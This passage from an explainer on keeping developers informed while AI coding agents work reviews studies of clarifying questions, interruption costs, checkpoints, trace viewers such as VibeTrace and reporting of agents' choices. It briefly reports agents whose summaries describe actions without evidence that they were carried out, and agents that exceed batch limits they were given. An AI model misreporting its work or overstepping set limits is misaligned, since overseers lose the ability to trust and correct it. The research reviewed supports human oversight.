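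## Asking the developer at decision points

An agent can stop at a decision point, where the request allows several designs, and ask the developer to choose. If it presents a plan instead, the agent has already made most of the choices, and a developer who skims the plan may approve one without noticing it.

If an agent asks before removing the two-second wait from the online shop's checkout, for example, the developer learns that the wait exists and conflicts with the test's one-second limit. But most choices in a program matter much less, so the agent needs a way to decide which ones to ask about.

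### When a question is worth the interruption

The basic rule is to ask when:

*chance that the default guess is wrong × cost of undoing it > cost of the interruption*

*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) describes a more general version, based on 1999 work by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz. The agent can notify the developer, ask a question, draft some work or stay silent. It estimates how useful each option would be to this developer, subtracts the disruption it would cause at that moment, and picks the option with the highest result, which will often be silence.

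The numbers below are invented to illustrate the basic rule. They assume that an interruption costs the developer ten minutes.

| Choice | Chance the guess is wrong | Time to undo it | Expected loss | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a button | 30% | 2 min | 0.6 min | No |
| What to do about the payment wait | 20% | 60 min | 12 min | Yes |
| Whether a new password reset link cancels the old one | 10% | 60 min | 6 min | No |

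The agent is most likely to get the button wrong, but that mistake is too cheap to justify a question.

This calculation only counts wrong guesses. If the agent guesses right about the reset links, the developer still won't know that there was a choice. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that this later loses the developer 24 minutes, perhaps because a customer complains about a dead link. That raises the expected loss from six minutes to 12, so the agent should now ask. For a mistake that would lose 60 minutes, including lost understanding lowers the threshold for asking from a 17% chance of a wrong guess to about 7%.

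The agent could also make the choice itself and mention it in its report, which takes the developer a few seconds to read. Asking is better only if it keeps the agent from guessing wrong, or if choosing makes the developer think harder than reading would.

The rule also assumes that the developer can answer. If there is a 50% chance of a useful answer, the question prevents only about half of the expected loss from wrong guesses. The agent has to estimate all these quantities, and current products don't appear to do so. Bui and Evangelopoulos checked the public documentation of five coding products, including ones from Cursor, GitHub and Anthropic, and found that none described calculating how much an interruption would disrupt the developer.

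### Noticing that a choice is open

Some gaps in a request are easy to miss. One programming problem in *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the phrase "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. *ClarifyCodeBench* sorts the gaps in its deliberately incomplete problems into ten types, including undefined terms, missing units, unstated tie-breaking rules, and special cases such as what to return when a problem has no solution.

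The simplest way to look for gaps is to have the model rate the request. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that tells an agent to score the request from 0 to 1 before acting. Zero means the request allows exactly one correct solution, and 0.5 means it leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has an unstated preference. If the score reaches a set threshold, the agent must ask. The score doesn't reflect how serious a mistake would be, so an agent using it might ask about the button as readily as about the payment wait.

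CONTRA, a method that Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, developed at Peking University, tests whether a choice makes any difference to the program:

1. The model lists possible questions, each with two plausible answers. It stops when two rounds in a row add nothing new, or at a preset limit.
2. It drops questions that don't concern the program's required behaviour or that the request already answers. To drop a question as answered, it has to cite the text that answers it.
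3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other. It then runs all six on at least seven shared inputs.
4. It keeps the question if the two groups produce different outputs for at least one input. An output counts only if two of the three programs in a group agree on it, so one faulty program can't create a false difference.
5. It asks the surviving questions one at a time and skips any that earlier answers have settled.

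For "the square of A + B", the inputs 2 and 3 would give 25 under one reading and 7 under the other, so CONTRA would keep the question. An older method, ClarifyGPT, checks whether programs written from the same request produce different outputs, without assuming particular answers to a clarifying question. It asks many more unnecessary questions, partly because outputs also differ when one of the programs has a bug.

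CONTRA can detect only choices that change the program's output. An agent could put payment retries in the checkout code or in a separate service, and both versions might behave identically in every test. CONTRA wouldn't prompt the developer about choices like this, although they are the ones Naur cared about most.

### How often agents ask

*ClarifyCodeBench* tested six models on 419 programming problems, each with one to three details deleted. Each problem needed about 1.6 questions on average, but GPT-5 asked 0.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.3. Claude asked slightly fewer when it could reason for longer. When two details were missing, even the best model asked about both only 8% of the time.

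Questions from a newer model, GPT-5.5, were more precise but still missed most of the gaps. In the *CONTRA* experiments, 59% of its questions concerned a real gap, but they covered only 15% of the gaps. With CONTRA, coverage rose to 37%, and half of the questions concerned a real gap. The share of problems the model solved correctly rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%.

The model may often have guessed what was missing, or its training data may have included the original problems, which were public. If agents can usually guess correctly, the case for asking depends more on what the developer learns from the question. These benchmarks can't measure that, because another model answers the questions.

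Answers made more difference on larger programs. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to replace each of 500 GitHub issues from open-source Python projects with a vague summary. GPT-4o also played the user, using the full issue to answer the agents' questions. Agents required to ask questions resolved up to 74% more issues than agents given only the summary. When Claude Sonnet 4 had to ask questions, it resolved 89% as many issues as it did when given the full text.

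The agents almost never asked questions when they weren't told to. Vijayvargiya and colleagues then mixed vague and complete issues and told the agents they could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the vague issues. When the instructions said that questions were critical to success, Claude missed 18% of the vague issues and asked unnecessarily about 3% of the complete ones. The same instructions had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder, which never asked, while Llama 3.1 asked about almost everything.

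Agents can also ask too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of simulated office tasks that were missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through its work on average, and Claude asked its first halfway through. By then an agent may already have built on a wrong guess.

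*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four agent programs, one of them Codex. It removed or blurred a task's goal, its context (such as which data source to use) or its constraints (such as which files were off limits). The table gives average results for complete requests and for those with something removed. The last column estimates the results if every agent that asked had received the full information.

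| Missing from the request | Finished the task | Respected the limits | Did both | Did both, with questions answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent has a reason to ask about a missing goal because it can't get far without one, but it can finish a task without noticing that it has broken a limit it didn't know about. For example, nothing stops an agent from deleting the shop's two-second wait. The test is harsh, since an agent may have no hint that the limit exists. For the same reason, developers can't rely on an agent's questions to protect unwritten rules.

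How often agents asked questions depended more on the agent program than on the model. When requests were incomplete or unclear, agents asked in 27% of runs in a program called NullClaw and in 9% to 11% of runs in Codex and two other programs. Nobody replied in these automated runs, so the rates may differ when a developer is present.

Claude Code can ask the developer questions in plan mode, but Kasibatla and colleagues found that it did so only occasionally, even when programmers were planning features with many open choices.

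### What to ask and how to word it

In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 gained about as much information from four questions per issue as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. Qwen and DeepSeek-V2 asked questions straight away, including some about details they could have looked up. DeepSeek also asked about technical details that the person reporting the issue often wouldn't know. Unnecessary questions waste the user's effort, and according to *Asking What Matters* (2026), the answers can also add irrelevant information to the model's context.

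An agent working on the shop's checkout could word its question in several ways:

- **Too broad:** "How should payment retries work?" The developer would have to design the feature to answer this.
- **Unnecessary:** "Which file contains the retry code?" The agent can search for it.
- **Useful:** "The checkout waits two seconds before retrying a failed payment, so it can't finish within one second. Nothing in the code explains the wait. Should the shop keep it and retry in the background, which means telling customers that their payment is pending?"

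In the useful version, the agent describes the conflict, one possible solution and its effect on customers. It also tells the developer that the reason for the wait is missing. A developer who knows about the double charges can supply the reason, and one who doesn't can ask a colleague before the agent changes anything.

### Asking about test cases

Some questions are easier to answer about a specific case than about a general rule. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, which asks developers to confirm or reject test cases.

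In an example from the TiCoder paper, a programmer wants a function that recognises lowercase letters joined with an underscore. TiCoder generates several possible programs and tests, then prompts the programmer to say whether the function should accept `aa_bb_cc`. The programmer answers no, because they want only two groups of letters, and TiCoder discards the programs that accept it. The next question is whether the function should accept `aa_bb`, and the programmer answers yes. The programmer ends up with the approved tests and a ranked list of programs that fit the answers. They can also mark a case as undefined or, in one version, supply the correct output.

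To keep the number of questions low, TiCoder asks about the test that splits the candidate programs most evenly. It runs every test on every program, counts how many programs pass and how many fail, and scores the test by dividing the smaller count by the larger. If five programs pass and five fail, the score is 1, and either answer eliminates half of them. If nine pass and one fails, the score is 0.11, and one of the possible answers would eliminate only one program.

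In a study with 15 programmers, those using TiCoder were more likely to judge correctly whether generated code was right, and they reported less mental effort. On two sets of short Python problems, asking up to five questions raised the share of correct first suggestions by an average of 46 percentage points across four models. The researchers took the answers to these questions from the correct solutions, so the figure assumes perfect answers. Current models are also much stronger than the four tested, so they have less room for improvement.

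The shop's developer could answer a similar question about password resets: "A customer requests two links. Does the first one still work?" The scenario is easy to picture, and the answer translates directly into a test. But each answer settles only one case, and Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not scale to code whose tests need a complicated setup. A developer could also confirm every case correctly without learning how the program produces the results.

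### Aporia and its Decision Bank

Aporia, which Kasibatla and colleagues presented in April 2026, is a Visual Studio Code extension built around questions about general rules. It runs three copies of Claude Code, one to write questions, one to write tests and one to change the program.

The researchers explain it with a fictional conference organiser called Nikos, who has a web application for managing submitted papers and wants to control who can see what:

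1. Nikos types this goal into a sidebar.
2. Aporia shows up to five yes/no questions at a time. One asks, "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?"
3. Nikos clicks on the question to see reasons for each answer and links to the relevant code.
4. He answers yes. The question reminds him that he also wants to hide authors' names from reviewers, so he adds this in a comment.
5. Aporia adds the answer to the Decision Bank, a list in which Nikos can edit or withdraw any decision. He can also add his own, such as letting administrators see everything.
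6. For each decision, Aporia writes a test suite (a group of automated tests) and summarises each test in a comment.
7. When Nikos is satisfied, he clicks "Implement plan". The agent changes the program and runs the tests, and Nikos then tries out the application with the Decision Bank as his checklist.

In single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote a paper, but authors don't know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither side knows. An ordinary agent might put the single-blind rule in the middle of a long plan, and Nikos might approve it without realising there was an alternative. Aporia's question didn't mention double-blind review either, so a quick "yes" would also have produced a single-blind system. Nikos got what he wanted because the question made him stop and think.

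The researchers chose yes/no questions after trial users found it tiring to write out every answer. Showing too many questions at once overwhelmed people, while showing too few left them waiting.

### Results of the Aporia study

The 14 programmers each planned one feature with Claude Code and another with Aporia, with the same model and time limit. One feature controlled access to papers, and the other helped administrators choose reviewers. Half of the programmers used Aporia first.

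Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, and 13.5 times as many in response to a question. The researchers then checked the rules, or policies, that participants described from memory against the code.

| Average per participant | Aporia | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Policies described | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| Described policies that the code contradicted | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Policies in the code that the participant left out | 1.7 | 2.6 (no clear difference) |

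Participants averaged slightly more than one false belief about what their program did when they used Claude Code, and about 0.5 when they used Aporia. The estimated reduction is 79% after adjusting for the task and the order of the tools, and about 61% without adjustment. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few participants, but this is some of the best evidence so far that an interface can improve a developer's mental model.

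Nine participants said that Aporia raised points they hadn't considered. Its references to the code helped some of them learn about the existing program. One participant would normally have rejected a limit of three reviewers per paper but accepted it after Aporia showed that the code already had one. Participants made more decisions with Aporia but didn't report more mental effort.

The study can't show whether the improvement came from answering questions, from seeing the answers in a list, or from the tests. The tests probably contributed least to participants' understanding, because 11 of the 14 said they didn't always engage with them. Participants rated the Decision Bank's usefulness 4.4 out of 5 on average, and the tests' 3.3. Researchers could test whether having to choose matters by comparing Aporia with an agent that makes the same decisions itself and displays them in the same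 list.

Participants also described only what the program did, and they did so minutes after planning it. Their descriptions didn't show whether they knew how its parts fitted together or would remember the rules a month later. Aporia turns each decision into a test, so it can't record a structural decision that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.

Other problems came up during the sessions:

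- Four participants found some questions irrelevant. One called them "too detailed" at one point and "too obvious" at another.
- One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions.
- The same person added a rule excluding reviewers who had mentored or funded an author, although the program held no data on mentoring or funding.
- Three had trouble changing the goal partway through, and two preferred the smoother flow of an ordinary agent.

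Aporia can also fail to ask an important question, and the developer then has to notice the gap without help. Participants said they would use Aporia for critical work or when they were unsure what they wanted, and would choose an ordinary agent for small edits with clear goals.

### What interruptions cost

Most developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues wanted agents to pause when instructions were unclear, but a badly timed pause can waste a lot of their time. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. Another study they cite followed 17 developers through 4,910 tasks and found that interrupting themselves could be more disruptive than being interrupted by others. A developer who keeps checking whether the agent has a question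 may therefore lose more time than one who waits for a notification.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of a GPT-4 programming assistant. One responded only when the user prompted it. Another also offered help and changed code unprompted. The third, Codellaborator, did the same and showed what it was doing, with its own moving cursor, a status bubble and conversations attached to particular lines of code. Eighteen computer science students used each version for one small Python project and rated the experience from 1 to 7.

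| Average | Prompt only | Unprompted help | Codellaborator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt disrupted (1–7) | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Knew what the AI was doing (1–7) | 6.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Time to take in each AI response | 34.5 s | 19.8 s | 18.7 s |

Students took in the assistant's responses faster when it stepped in unprompted, but they felt much more disrupted and didn't finish their projects any sooner. Pu and colleagues conclude that the visible cursor and attached conversations reduced disruption, but the difference in ratings between the two versions that offered help unprompted could be due to chance.

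The two versions stepped in 398 times. Students engaged with 53% of these offers, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% disruptive. Offers worked best at natural breaks, such as after a student had pasted in several lines (73% engaged) or run the program (67%). Disruptions were most common when students were writing code they had already planned, and rare during debugging. The assistant also offered help after 30 seconds of inactivity in case the student was stuck, but often the student was thinking.

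Several students worried about understanding their code less well when the assistant took the initiative, but the study didn't test their understanding. The participants were also writing code themselves, whereas someone using a coding agent is more likely to be working on another task when a question arrives. If they miss it, the agent may sit idle until they come back.

Questions take the least of the developer's time at the start, while the developer is still thinking about the request. If a question at that point takes one minute instead of ten, the agent in the illustrative example should ask about the password reset links, even if we don't count lost understanding. Some choices appear only once the agent has read the code or run the tests. It could save those questions for a natural break and meanwhile continue with work that doesn't depend on the answers.

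### Reporting choices afterwards

An agent can also list its choices when it finishes instead of interrupting the developer. Fang and colleagues turned CONTRA into a Claude Code plugin that does this. One model extracts decisions from the agent's final report, while another looks for decisions in the request and the changed code without reading the report. The plugin then combines the two lists. For some choices, it also writes an alternative version of the code and a test that shows how the two versions behave differently.

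In one demonstration, the agent was asked to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a Python library for fetching web pages. The agent reported that it had added Brotli support and updated the documentation. The plugin listed five decisions behind this change. One was to leave the minimum version of another library unchanged, although Brotli needed a newer one, so some users would not get the feature the documentation described. The agent took 40 seconds and cost $0.47, and the plugin's list added 90 seconds and $0.17.

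The researchers also tried the plugin on 40 changes to single functions in six Python projects. It found 262 decisions, more than six per change, and 44% of them did not appear in the agent's own report. Only 3% of the decisions that Claude Code reported without the plugin, but 46% of those it reported with the plugin, came with an explanation of what the request had left open, what the agent chose and what it could have done instead.

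These figures come from a model's assessment, and some of the decisions may have been trivial. No developers took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would read six decisions after every small change, or remember them better than the rest of the agent's report.

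## Interrupting, redirecting and slowing the agent

Current tools let developers intervene without waiting for the agent to ask. They can stop a run, correct it while it continues, return to an earlier state or start a second attempt. These controls differ in when they take effect and in what happens to the work already done.

| Control | When it takes effect | What happens to the work |
|---|---|---|
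| Stop (Escape in Claude Code) | At once | The agent drops the command it is running. Finished edits stay. |
| Correct (Enter in Claude Code) | After the tool calls in progress | The run continues with the new instruction. Finished edits stay. |
| Queue a follow-up (Tab in Codex's command-line program) | After the current run | The agent finishes the original request first. |
| Return to a checkpoint (`/rewind` in Claude Code) | At once | Claude Code restores the files, the conversation or both. |
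| Fork (`/branch` in Claude Code) | At once | A new session starts with a copy of the conversation. The original session stays as it was. |

The pause that Searls asked for is harder to find. In Claude Code, a developer can stop the agent, discuss the problem and tell it to continue. But Anthropic explains that Escape cancels the running tool call, so an agent eight minutes into a ten-minute test suite has to restart the tests.

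According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, a developer can type `/btw` to ask a quick question while the agent keeps working. The model answers from the conversation so far, including the files it has read and the decisions it has made, but it can't open a file or run a command to check. The exchange never enters the main conversation, so a developer could use `/btw` to ask why the agent is changing the payment code but would have to send any objection separately.

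### When a new message reaches the model

A correction typed during a run can reach the model only with the agent program's next query. If the agent has just started a five-minute command, the correction may not reach the model for five minutes.

Claude Code shows a waiting message in grey until the model starts responding to it. The developer can press Ctrl+Enter to move a running command to the background and deliver the message immediately. If the model is only writing a response, or the work can't move to the background, Ctrl+Enter interrupts the run instead.

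Codex divides the keys differently. *Mid-Turn Steering in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Enter sends a message into the current run, while Tab saves it for the next one. Vaughan suggests Enter for urgent corrections and Tab for follow-up work. However, *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, one user's account of the desktop app, reports that the "Steer" feature delivered messages only after the current run had finished. This is a single report about a product that changes often, but a developer who moves between tools could easily believe that a correction has taken effect while the agent is still following the old instruction.

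Stopping or correcting the agent does not undo the changes it has already made. Suppose the agent is renaming a payment function that nine files use, and the developer stops it after it has updated five. The program may no longer start, and the developer has to make sense of a half-finished change. The agent can finish or reverse the renaming, but only if the developer realises that it needs to.

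Redirecting an agent therefore takes less work before it edits the program. In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) analysed 500 runs in which the model Qwen3-coder tried to fix reported bugs. In the 476 runs that included an edit to the source code, the first edit came a median of 60% of the way through the agent's actions. Until then, the agent mostly read files, ran commands and tried to reproduce the bug.

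The PAUSE system blocks the agent's first edit. A second model reads what the agent has found and writes a repair plan, and the agent then continues with that plan in its conversation. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner, this raised the rate of fixed bugs by 16.8% in one agent program. Stepping in earlier gave the planner too little evidence, while stepping in later meant the plan had to overturn work the agent had already built on.

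No people took part, and the gain came with advice from a different model. But a program can easily detect the first edit, and a tool could check in with the developer at that same moment. By then the agent would have something specific to report, and the developer could still redirect it without leaving half-finished edits behind.

### What a checkpoint can't restore

Once the agent has edited files, the developer may want to go back. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each prompt, so rewinding normally undoes everything the agent did in response to that prompt, including the parts that were right. Anthropic describes three ways to do it, and they have different effects on what the agent can remember:

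- Restoring both the code and the conversation removes the failed attempt from the agent's working record. The agent may then make the same mistake again unless the developer explains what went wrong.
- Restoring only the code keeps that record, so the agent can use it to try something else.
- Restoring only the conversation keeps the edits but removes the agent's record of making them. The developer then has code whose reasons neither party can look up in the current conversation.

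Rewinding may leave the files in a state the project was never in. Claude Code tracks edits made with its own editing tools, but usually misses changes made by shell commands, such as one that replaces a word throughout the project. It also misses most edits by subagents, which the main agent starts to do part of the work. It normally doesn't capture changes the developer makes in another program, and it skips some linked files. A developer who doesn't know this may rewind and think a change is gone when part of it remains.

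Rewinding does nothing outside the project's files. If the agent adds a column to a shop's live database and emails 200 customers, the developer can restore the code from an hour ago, but the column will still be there and the customers will still have the email. The old code may not work with the changed database. Permission rules can prevent an agent from taking such actions.

Checkpoints also expire. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for only the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. To undo a change after its snapshot is gone, a developer needs Git, the standard system for recording versions of a program.

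Cline, another coding agent, takes a snapshot every time it edits a file or runs a command, so the developer has more points to return to. Cline's *Checkpoints* recommends using these snapshots in place of careful review: "let Cline move fast and roll back if something goes wrong." It adds that the cost of a mistake then "drops to nearly zero".

That holds for a broken button that the developer notices within a minute, but not for the shop's double charges, which might appear weeks later, when other changes already depend on the faulty code. The developer has to notice a mistake before rolling it back, and reading the change is one of the main ways to notice it.

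### VibeTrace and forking from an earlier step

Forking lets the developer try another attempt without giving up the first. Claude Code copies the conversation into a new session, but both sessions use the same project directory unless the developer sets up a separate working copy of the files. The developer also has to find where the first attempt went wrong, which can be hard in a long log.

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) built VibeTrace, a tool for this. They first interviewed 12 people who had used coding agents for more than a year: eight software engineers, two product managers and two designers. Most reviewed a run only after it had finished, though some watched when a task was risky or unclear.

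The interviewees doubted the agents' summaries, which often described actions without evidence that the agents had carried them out. When something failed, they could see the error message but had to work out the cause themselves. They also disliked both ways of correcting a run, because letting the agent continue could spread the mistake and starting again threw away work they had already checked.

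VibeTrace runs on top of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and draws a diagram of the run as it happens. It builds the diagram from recorded actions instead of the agent's account of them:

1. It logs each action, such as reading a file, running a command or asking the user a question, with its output, its duration and the state that resulted.
2. It groups the actions by subtask and draws each one as a point in a flow from the request to the outcome. Larger points took longer, and failed actions are red.
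3. The developer clicks on a point to see the matching part of the log.
4. To change direction, the developer picks an earlier point and types a new instruction. The agent continues from there on a new branch, and the old branch stays visible for comparison.

One participant in a later study had an agent build a web application that suggests meals. They had agreed on the features, but the agent then chose a visual style the participant didn't want. The participant forked the run from the point just before the agent started building, which kept the discussion of features and dropped the design work. On the new branch, the participant told the agent to settle the style first, and the agent asked several questions before it built anything.

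A trace of the agent's actions is better evidence than a summary, but like a diff, it leaves out designs the agent never considered and reasons nobody wrote down.

### What the VibeTrace studies measured

Yan and colleagues tested the diagrams with 20 people who had experience with coding agents. Each person answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real runs, five using VibeTrace and five using OpenCode's ordinary text log. Each question was about what the agent had done, where an error occurred or what caused it.

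| Average | VibeTrace | Text log |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 95% | 76% |
| Time per question | 44.0 s | 99.7 s |

People were more accurate with the diagram and took less than half the time. The same people used both formats, so the difference doesn't come from one group being better at reading logs. The questions suited the tool, though, since a diagram that marks failures in red should help people find failures. Participants also answered specific questions about somebody else's finished run, whereas a developer watching a live run has to work out what to ask.

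This is evidence that people can understand a run better, but not that they better understand the program it produces. The questions didn't cover how the resulting code worked or why it was structured that way. A developer could correctly trace a failure to a missing permission without knowing how the new feature stores its data.

Only eight people used VibeTrace to direct an agent. They did so in a separate study with two tasks, a report on film profits and a web application that turns photographs into bead patterns. They found the tool easy to use, and six of them spent most of their time in the diagram. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether forking helped them more than an ordinary correction would have.

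VibeTrace also turns corrections into "skills", written instructions that the agent can load in later tasks. Yan and colleagues tested these five times on the same 20 reported bugs. Agents fixed 68% of the bugs with the skills and 65% without them, a difference of less than one bug per round. The skills also cut the cost by 15.5%.

No developers took part, so these figures don't measure whether developers understood more or steered well. The benchmark's software checked whether each fix had worked, and whenever one hadn't, the system forked the run with the same stock advice.

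### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

There is much more data on how often people step in than on what they understand when they do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code using session records. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%.

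Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of runs, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%. Anthropic suggests that beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight, and that the rise in interruptions points to some form of active monitoring.

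The Decoder's article *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts more weight on how small the rise was, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both readings fit the figures. The rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still left about 91% of runs uninterrupted. They may have followed those runs and found nothing to correct, or they may not have been watching.

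Anthropic's breakdown of the reasons helps a little. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions and found these to be the most common:

- The user supplied missing technical context or a correction (32%).
- The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).
- The user had enough help to continue alone (7%).
- The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing by hand (7%).
- The user changed the requirements (5%).

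A developer who makes a technical correction must know something relevant, though perhaps only where a file is, but can notice that the agent has been stuck for ten minutes without understanding the code.

The rise could have causes other than closer attention. A developer who approves every action can redirect the agent by refusing one, so interruptions may replace refusals once the approval prompts are gone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. People who found the tool unhelpful may also have stopped using it before their 750th session.

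Developers may interrupt an agent less often because it needs less correcting, so a drop in interruptions doesn't prove that they are paying less attention. Among Anthropic staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The February figures date from when Claude Code asked for approval by default. Anthropic began making Auto mode the default in August 2026, so many new users have since started without routine approvals and may not go through the same change. Researchers could test what people understand at either stage by stopping runs at random moments and asking them what the agent is doing, why, and what it will probably do next.

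### Why a developer who has lost track can't tell when to interrupt

To interrupt an agent in time, a developer has to notice that it is doing something they didn't expect. Suppose two people are watching an agent work on the shop's checkout, and the log shows that it has removed a two-second delay. One knows the delay was there because of the card company's false failure reports, and reaches for the Escape key. The other sees no reason to interrupt, because the agent seems to be making a slow page faster, as they asked.

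An agent can investigate, edit and test in a sensible order while preparing a change that won't work. Patel and colleagues make this point about automatic monitors, which look for signs of trouble such as repetition or skipped steps. A developer who has lost track of what the agent is doing is in much the same position. They can react to errors and delays, but they have no sign of a design mistake that causes neither.

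A developer who has fallen behind needs time to catch up, and the agent keeps working in the meantime. The developer could stop it first, but stopping seems wasteful without a reason to suspect a problem. So the controls work best for developers who are already following the run, and those who most need to stop and look are unlikely to see a reason to.

Claude Code has an optional feature, "You should know", in which a second agent rereads the conversation from time to time and looks for one thing the developer may have missed, such as a trade-off the main agent made without mentioning it. It shows a short note, and the developer can ask to learn more, dismiss it or mark it as already known. This could give a distracted developer a reason to look. But the second agent can't open files, so it can only work from the conversation. It is unlikely to raise the double charges unless they have come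 up there, either in the developer's messages or in the code.

### Limiting speed and batch size

A slower agent would give developers more time to notice such things. Searls's speed limit is only a proposal, as is the deliberate use of small batches to protect understanding. There is weak evidence for turn-by-turn editing, in which the developer accepts each edit before the agent makes another.

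The agent's pace makes it hard for developers to keep up. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The average prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading that much would take ten minutes at about 240 words a minute, a typical speed for ordinary prose, and code usually takes longer. Half of all runs in the February data finished within about 45 seconds.

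Products are also getting faster. Anthropic's Fast Mode for Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as quickly. A speed limit would go against this trend, and it would slow the trivial parts of a change as much as the important ones. An agent would probably help the developer more by pausing for a minute before changing how payments work than by printing every line slowly.

Smaller batches leave the agent's speed alone and limit how much it does before the developer looks. The people who know most about a task currently do the opposite:

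| Average per prompt | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions by the agent | 5 | 12 |
| Words of output | 600 | 3,200 |

Claude rated each person's expertise from how they worked in the session, so an accountant could count as an expert when automating the monthly accounts. Experts also succeeded more often. They may give instructions that let the agent do more work, or know what to check afterwards. So large batches aren't always a sign of carelessness, but the data don't show whether the experts understood the code.

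The agent also tended to take more actions per prompt in sessions where the user made fewer of the decisions. It took about eight when users made most of the decisions about how to carry out the work, and about 16 when the agent made most of the decisions about what to do.

The evidence for turn-by-turn editing comes from *(Im)Paired Programming*, which found a link between accepting edits file by file and better comprehension, though the link may not be causal. Claude Code's Manual mode requires people to approve each edit, but they can do so without reading it.

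Cutting a change into pieces can also hide its design. If an agent moves payment retries into the background over six small edits, a developer may find each edit reasonable without seeing that customers will now leave the checkout before their payment has gone through. Limiting each batch to one decision, however many files that involves, would probably help more. The agent also has to stay within the limit, which some agents in the Waypoint experiment did not do.

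### Using the short waits

Working in small batches means waiting more often, usually for a minute or two. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied these waits in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewing 12 daily agent users, including four software engineers, at a large technology company in October 2026.

The interviewees couldn't predict how long a run would take. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after noticing the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the stream of reasoning and actions hard to follow, and watching it felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work during waits, and seven used their phones or social media. Some of them found it hard to get back to the task.

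Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a second chat beside the agent's own. It reads the agent's reasoning and code as they appear and lists decisions the user's prompt left open, along with ideas for what to do next. The user can ask about a decision or draft the next prompt. Sidecar can't change the work, so people can think aloud without triggering an unwanted edit.

Sixteen people tried Sidecar, each spending about 15 minutes on one task with it and 15 on another without it. Only eight of them were programming, and they built a tool for planning shared meals and a browser game, using Google's Antigravity agent with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The other eight generated videos. The table covers both groups, and its ratings are medians on a seven-point scale.

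| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the user left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Felt that their attention was fragmented | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

People stayed with the task more when they had Sidecar, but found it more demanding. The drop in time away may be smaller for programming, since the people making videos switched away more when they didn't have Sidecar. Five participants mentioned the tool's novelty, which might wear off.

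Six participants noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One, who was building the game, realised from Sidecar that they wanted a different one and stepped in. In the session without Sidecar, this participant had lacked that early warning, as people who have lost track usually do, and had not understood what the agent was doing until they saw the finished interface.

The list has to match what the user can judge. A designer with no programming background saw real gaps in an algorithm but had wanted to leave those to the agent. The designer would have preferred to know where the agent got the spacing and the font. Suggestions about the next step were welcome, but those about later steps, or those that came in quick succession, became tiring.

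Pu and colleagues measured participants' attention and asked how involved they felt, but didn't test whether they understood the finished program. Many participants paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat, so they may have learned what the agent decided without learning how the code implemented those decisions.

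## Showing changes in a form the developer can follow

A developer usually has to read a diff to find out how the code carries out an agent's decisions. This works well for a few lines in one file, which the developer can read along with the surrounding code. After a change to thirty files, the developer also needs to know what the program now does differently, which parts depend on one another, and why the agent built it that way. With only a diff, they have to work all of this out from the changed lines.

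### What a file-by-file diff hides

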